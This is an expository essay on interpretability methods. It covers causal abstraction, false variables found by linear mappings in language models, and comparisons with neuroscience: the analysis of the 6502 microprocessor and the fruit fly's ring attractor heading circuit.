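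Networks that do the same task with perfect accuracy can also differ in how many units they use for it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that all learned to track whether the number of 1s in a string is even. The smallest group that carried this information in swaps contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Are linear mappings safe?

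The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only simple mappings. A later layer can easily read a variable that lies along a direction, so a linear mapping is more likely to find something the network uses. This rule excludes the perfect match with untrained Pythia models, but it could also exclude real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. They knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model.

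A more serious problem is that linear mappings can also create variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that has one extra neuron. The neuron is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the model controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

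Suppose a negative value along this second direction gives "is" and a positive value gives "are". The state for "the man next to the counter" is (−1, −0.5), and the state for "the woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5). As in the earlier example, a rotation by 45° lets an experimenter swap the sums of the coordinates and keep their differences. The man's sum is −1.5 and the woman's is 0.5. Giving the man's state the woman's sum changes it to (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural, although the gender neuron does nothing.

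The same effect appears in an ordinary Pythia model without an added neuron. This example wouldn't mislead anyone, because the model normally writes "is" after "the woman". A more plausible case occurs when Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, where the variable is the carry. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

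Rotations had failed to find this variable. When the researchers also let the mapping stretch and skew just two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps worked well at layer 20. But removing those two dimensions from the model's state only reduced its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same information about the carry could also be used to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. The mapping apparently connected a direction that distinguishes sums with a carry to an unrelated direction that changes the answer.

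Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model never uses those dimensions. But the small drop is still good evidence that successful swaps aren't enough to show that a model uses the dimensions being swapped. *Parasite Features* proves that rotations alone can produce such false variables, though under stricter conditions. The scores for $L$ in Alpaca therefore can't rule out the same explanation. A useful test would be to remove the coordinates assigned to $L$ and see whether Alpaca gets worse at comparing prices.

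### Trying the mapping on new inputs

Another way to exclude false matches is to train a mapping on some inputs and test it on different ones. Wu and colleagues trained a mapping for $L$ with the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it with the range 2.51 to 5.51. It scored 0.94 with the first range and 0.95 with the second. The mapping for both boundaries scored 0.83 in each of two separate tests, one that added irrelevant text to the prompt and one that asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

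For comparison, they trained mappings on a model of the same size with random weights. The best score was 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero in all the tests with changed prompts. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings for Pythia also did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Testing on new inputs is therefore a good way to detect a mapping that has memorised its training examples.

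Testing on new inputs doesn't always help. The false carry variable in Llama also worked on sums that the researchers hadn't used to train the mapping. Méloux and colleagues' exclusive-or network has only four combinations of inputs, so all 159 assignments already fit every possible case. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that an explanation should also help predict how a network will change with further training. Two algorithms that fit the present network equally well could perform differently on this test. But nobody seems to have checked whether it would leave only one algorithm for the tiny networks.

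We can't always use simplicity to choose between the remaining explanations either. "Output q, but reverse it if p is on" and "output p, but reverse it if q is on" are equally short descriptions of exclusive or. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with the same kind of symmetry, where exchanging two parts of a model turns one of two minimal explanations into the other. Any rule that treats the two parts alike ranks the two explanations equally.

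### Accepting more than one description

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation is meant to predict or control a network, several could work equally well.

Two algorithms can pass the swap test without contradicting each other, because they predict the effects of different interventions. One predicts what happens when an experimenter changes the coordinates assigned to $L$, and the other predicts what happens when the experimenter changes those assigned to the midpoint. The algorithms conflict only if someone claims that one of them is how the network really performs the task. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this claim requires evidence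 that singles out one algorithm.

Choosing one algorithm may still not settle where the network implements it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one mapping can connect the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where the network represents each variable.

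Geiger and colleagues take a position between these views. They say a network implements any algorithm that passes under some permitted mapping, but they don't think every such algorithm explains what the network does. Their example is a circuit that compares two pairs of items, like the small network that Sutter and colleagues studied. The circuit checks whether the first pair matches, but works out the final answer directly from all four items, without checking the second pair separately. An analyst can still calculate whether the second pair matches, because it does exactly when the result for the first pair agrees with the final answer. A mapping can therefore make the circuit pass the test for an algorithm that checks each pair in turn.

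The difference matters when new kinds of items appear. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and also knows up from down. If the child checks each pair in turn, they only need to recognise whether two arrows match to learn the task with arrows, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. A child who had learned the final answer for each combination of shapes and faces would not have this advantage.

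The same reasoning can favour an algorithm that fits slightly less well. Alpaca gets 15% of the price comparisons wrong, so an algorithm that also copied its mistakes could score higher than one that always compares prices correctly. But copying the mistakes would make the algorithm longer, and the extra rules might apply only to the prompts researchers had already tried. Geiger and colleagues think the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation if it predicts more about new cases.

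They cite later research in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks, including price comparisons in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. An engineer who only wants to change Alpaca's answers to a fixed set of prompts can use any mapping that works on those prompts. But to predict how Alpaca will compare prices in lira, the engineer needs a variable that the model itself sets correctly when the currency changes.

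## Two physical circuits: a fly's heading neurons and a microprocessor

Wu and colleagues could compare four algorithms for Alpaca because they had chosen its task and knew several ways to do it. Neuroscientists don't choose the task a brain circuit performs, so they often have to work out what it computes before asking how. Two researchers tried this on a computer chip with standard neuroscience methods and failed, but others succeeded with a small circuit in the fruit fly's brain.

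### A chip examined like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, so they could check whether an analysis had found the right answer. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed its circuits under a microscope, and traced 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) and their connections. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording used it to run the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

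The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. The simplest one-bit adder outputs the XOR of two bits as the sum and their AND as the carry, so 1 + 1 gives 0 and carries 1. A successful analysis would recover at least part of this hierarchy.

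Jonas and Kording first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For about 45% of the transistors, this made no difference, and for nearly as many it stopped all three games. Another 186 stopped only one game. These transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as addition, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that subtracts while it starts up, a fault in the subtraction circuit would stop it and leave the other two running, but the fault would also stop any other program that subtracts.

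Next they treated each switch from off to on as a "spike", the electrical pulse of a neuron, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as some neurons in the visual system do. None of the five they present has a direct role in setting brightness. The apparent preference probably arose because the stages of a game differ both in brightness and in what the processor is doing.

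Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet the whole group produced patterns that independent transistors would not. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms similar to brain waves. Neuroscientists find both in real brains, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation and do little to explain it. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

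The most promising result came from dimension reduction, which summarised the activity of all the transistors as mixtures of six signals. Some of the six closely followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real variables in the chip, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew.

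### Is the chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording list many differences between chips and brains, including that neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and work in parallel. They argue that the chip should still be easier to understand, because it has one type of transistor, behaves identically every time, and lets an experimenter reach every part. This answers objections about noise and size better than objections about organisation, because they also say that the parts of a large mammalian brain are much more specialised than those of the chip. Methods that look for specialised parts might therefore work better on brains.

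A more serious problem is that a processor's behaviour depends on a stored program. The same transistors run Donkey Kong and the other two games, and the code in memory determines which one runs. Comparing games was therefore a poor way to find out what the transistors do. A brain has no separate program of this kind, so damage to one area that disrupts only one ability is probably better evidence of what that area does than the equivalent result is for a transistor.

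The experiments were also limited because nobody played the games and the researchers did not control which instruction the chip was executing when they damaged it. They agree that such control would have made the results much more meaningful, but they went without it because neuroscientists can rarely isolate one computation in a brain. They describe their work as a test of the "naïve use" of these methods. It is good evidence that complete data and standard analysis are not enough to explain a circuit, but it gives no reason to think that a neuroscientist with a better question would have failed.

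*Connecting levels of analysis in the computational era* (Naud and Longtin, 2023) helps explain the failure. An algorithm contains no physical quantities such as voltages, so a researcher needs a model of what the measurements represent before connecting them to an algorithm. For the chip, such a model would treat a high voltage as 1, a low voltage as 0, and eight wires together as a number. Counting spikes discards this information, because a transistor that stays on throughout a calculation produces no new spikes. Jonas and Kording also thought better theories would have helped, and wrote that if they had known the chip has adders, "we could have searched for them".

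### How a ring of neurons keeps a heading

An animal that navigates in the dark has to remember which way it is facing and update that memory when it turns. A ring attractor is a network that can do both. Each neuron has a preferred heading, and the neurons form a circle in order of these headings. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other and those with different preferences inhibit each other, so activity settles into a single "bump" whose position represents the heading.

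Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analyse a simple version. If $\theta_j$ and $\theta_k$ are the preferred headings of neurons $j$ and $k$, the weight between them is

$$w_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\left[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j - \theta_k)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $J_E$ sets the strength of the part that depends on the angle, and $J_I$ is a negative number that adds the same inhibition everywhere. Take six neurons, 60° apart, with $J_E = 4$ and $J_I = -1$. Each neuron then has a weight of 1/2 to itself, 1/6 to its neighbours, −1/2 to the neurons 120° away, and −5/6 to the one opposite. Every neuron also receives a constant input of 2, and its activity settles at its total input, or at 0 if that is negative.

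Suppose the neuron for 0° has an activity of 6, its two neighbours have 3, and the others have 0. The neuron for 0° receives 6 × 1/2 from itself, 3 × 1/6 from each neighbour and the constant 2, which add up to 6. Each neighbour receives 3/2 from itself, 1 from the neuron for 0°, −3/2 from the other neighbour and the constant 2, which add up to 3. The other neurons receive negative totals and stay off, so the bump persists without input from the senses.

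A second set of connections moves the bump by adding weights of $v\sin(\theta_j - \theta_k)/N$, where $v$ is the turning speed. These excite the neuron ahead of the bump and inhibit the one behind it. Suppose a slow turn transfers one unit of activity per second from the neuron behind to the neuron ahead. If we treat each neuron as an arrow whose length is its activity, the last column below gives the direction of the average arrow.

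| Seconds of turning | Neuron for 300° | Neuron for 0° | Neuron for 60° | Neuron for 120° | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0° |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11° |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 21° |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 30° |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 39° |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 60° |

If the turn stops at any row, the activities stay as they are. After one second, for example, the neuron for 60° receives 4/2 + 6/6 − 2/2 + 2 = 4, which is its current activity. A turn at twice the speed transfers two units per second and reaches the same row in half the time. The bump's position therefore represents the turning speed added up over time. The brainstem circuit in Bechtel and Shagrir's example performs the same operation, integration, for eye movements.

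The same weights prevent the network from holding two headings at once. If an experimenter forces the neuron for 180° to an activity of 12, the input to the neuron for 0° falls by 10, and that neuron and its neighbours switch off.

The bump can stay at any heading only if the weights are exactly right. If $J_E$ were 3.6 instead of 4, the difference between the two neurons beside the peak would shrink over time, and a bump at 11° would slide back to 0°. Noorman and colleagues proved that a network of six neurons can hold every heading equally well at three particular values of $J_E$, although theorists had assumed that only a very large network could. They also proved that such a small network is more sensitive to noise and errors in its weights than a large one.

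### The evidence in the fruit fly

The theory came from research on mammals. Rats have cells that each fire when the animal faces a particular direction, even in the dark. In the mid-1990s several theorists proposed ring attractors to explain these cells. Turner-Evans (2017) notes that a 1995 model by Skaggs and colleagues specified connections through which turning signals could update the heading, but that experiments had provided little support for such mechanisms. The cells in mammals are spread over several brain areas, and Noorman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had been able to measure the connections among them.

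In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman reported activity in the fly that looked like the predicted bump. They fixed a fly's head, let it walk on a floating ball, and surrounded it with a screen whose images moved around it as it turned. They imaged neurons that each cover one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. The active wedges formed a single bump, about 80° wide, which moved around the doughnut as the fly turned. There was still only one bump when the screen showed two identical stripes, so these "compass neurons" were not simply copying the visual scene.

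In complete darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, though the error often grew over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the network sometimes kept its heading for more than 30 seconds. Seelig and Jayaraman recognised these as features of a ring attractor, but noted that processes inside each neuron, rather than signals from its neighbours, might keep it active.

In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested this by intervention. They made the compass neurons sensitive to light and used a laser to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring. As the second bump grew, the original faded and disappeared. After they switched the laser off, the artificial bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted gradually around the ring. If the neurons had been independent, exciting some would not have silenced others. If they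 had only competed for the highest activity, the bump should sometimes have jumped to a distant position.

Kim and colleagues compared two of the many connection patterns that can produce a ring attractor. In the first, the weights follow a cosine around the whole ring, as in the six-neuron example. In the second, excitation reaches only nearby neurons and inhibition is the same everywhere. Either would produce a single lasting bump. But under the cosine pattern, a narrow stimulus must be stronger to make the bump jump further, whereas under the local pattern the strength needed doesn't depend on distance. The laser power needed did not differ significantly between jumps of 90° and 180°, which favours the local pattern. So the six-neuron example illustrates the algorithm well but probably has the wrong weights for a fly.

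The description also didn't cover tethered flies that flew in darkness instead of walking. The bump persisted but seldom followed their turns. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tether deprived the flies of feedback from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation. If so, the memory still worked but no longer received the signal that the fly was turning.

The models also required neurons that push the bump around the ring, and two groups found them in 2017. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* describes one set that shifts the bump clockwise and another that shifts it anticlockwise. The fly needs them to track its heading properly in the dark, and stimulating them moves the bump predictably. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, by Turner-Evans and colleagues, also describes a circuit that moves the bump in response to turning speed.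 The journal's reviewers praised that paper for starting from "a clear-cut hypothesis for the neural mechanism". Researchers had described the job of these neurons, and roughly how they should connect, about twenty years before finding them in a fly, and a good computational description should predict new facts of this kind.

A later wiring diagram of the fly's brain confirmed the outline and corrected some details. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, a modelling paper from 2024, reports that compass neurons excite one another directly, while another cell type strongly inhibits the side of the ring opposite the bump. Several earlier models had sustained the bump through a loop with a third cell type, but the connections back from those cells turned out to be very weak. Different wiring can also support the same algorithm in different species. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The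 head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the circuits of flies and locusts and found that both can work as ring attractors, though the fly's circuit responds faster to turns and the locust's tolerates more noise.

More recent research extends the description to how flies combine information. Basnak, Kutschireiter and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, found that more informative cues produce a narrower, higher bump and that, when two cues conflict, the more informative one has more influence on the bump's position. A ring attractor whose connections from the senses can change with experience explains both results. The basic model alone would not explain them, because the activities in every row of the table add up to 12, however reliable the heading is. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*,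 a 2026 review, adds that the bump may follow conflicting signals only partly, jump or become unstable.

Other neurons use the heading to steer. According to *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026), one group of neurons in the same brain region appears to encode the direction the fly wants to go. These neurons change the balance between pairs of steering neurons, which turn the fly left or right until its heading matches its goal. An analyst's label for a pattern of activity is much more convincing when another part of the brain responds to the same quantity.

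### What the hypothesis contributed

Researchers studying the fly knew what to look for because the ring attractor model predicted a single bump, competition between bumps, gradual drift and a set of neurons that shift the bump. Each prediction could have failed. Jonas and Kording looked for correlations, groups and rhythms that almost any complicated system would have, so finding them could not confirm or refute an account of how the chip works.

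Testing a hypothesis about a circuit requires access to the circuit. The same theory had existed for rats since the 1990s, but neuroscientists could not test its proposed wiring in them. The fly's circuit is easier to test because it has few compass neurons, they lie in order around a ring, and geneticists can make them glow or respond to light. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called the result "the clearest, cleanest example that we have" of such a network.

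The fly's circuit also has a much simpler job than the chip. It tracks one angle, while a processor can run any program that fits in its memory. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in outcome came from the hypothesis and how much from the simplicity of the task. But the two causes are connected, because it is easier to guess a correct algorithm for a simple task.

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that people who study language models learn from neuroscience and work at all three of Marr's levels. They suggest describing a model's behaviour carefully before searching for the circuits behind it. They cite the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who remarked in 1961 that a wing would baffle anyone who didn't know that birds can fly. They also report György Buzsáki's opposing view that neuroscientists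 should start with what neurons do, because terms such as "memory" come from everyday psychology and may not match anything in the brain.

The fly's heading circuit supports Barlow's approach, but research on artificial networks gives Buzsáki some support. Nanda and colleagues found the angle method for modular addition by examining a trained network, and Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's two paths for addition by tracing its features. In both cases the researchers knew the task and could test the method they found by changing the network's internal states. A hypothesis can come from looking inside a network, as long as researchers then test it on evidence other than the observations that suggested it.

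Such tests are much easier to run in artificial networks than in brains. The fluorescent protein in Seelig and Jayaraman's flies took about 0.14 seconds to reach its peak and 0.38 seconds to fade, so it blurred the record of activity. Kim and colleagues' laser stimulated regions of the ring, not single connections. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation exactly, change any one of them, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. They can also train many copies from different starting weights. Another advantage, as He and colleagues point out, is that developers specify a network's training objective, while neuroscientists have to infer what a brain region is for. They add that a large model's abilities go well beyond its objective, so knowing that it learned to predict text isn't enough to determine what each part of it computes.

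Jonas and Kording could record everything in their simulated chip and intervene on it exactly, but their analysis still failed to explain how the chip worked. They lacked an experiment designed around one computation. A researcher who suspected that the chip adds could run a short program that calculates 3 + 4, replace the 3 in the register with a 5 from another run, and check whether the answer changes from 7 to 9. Repeating this with other numbers and other parts of the chip would locate the adder and its inputs, without a search for transistors specific to a game such as Donkey Kong.
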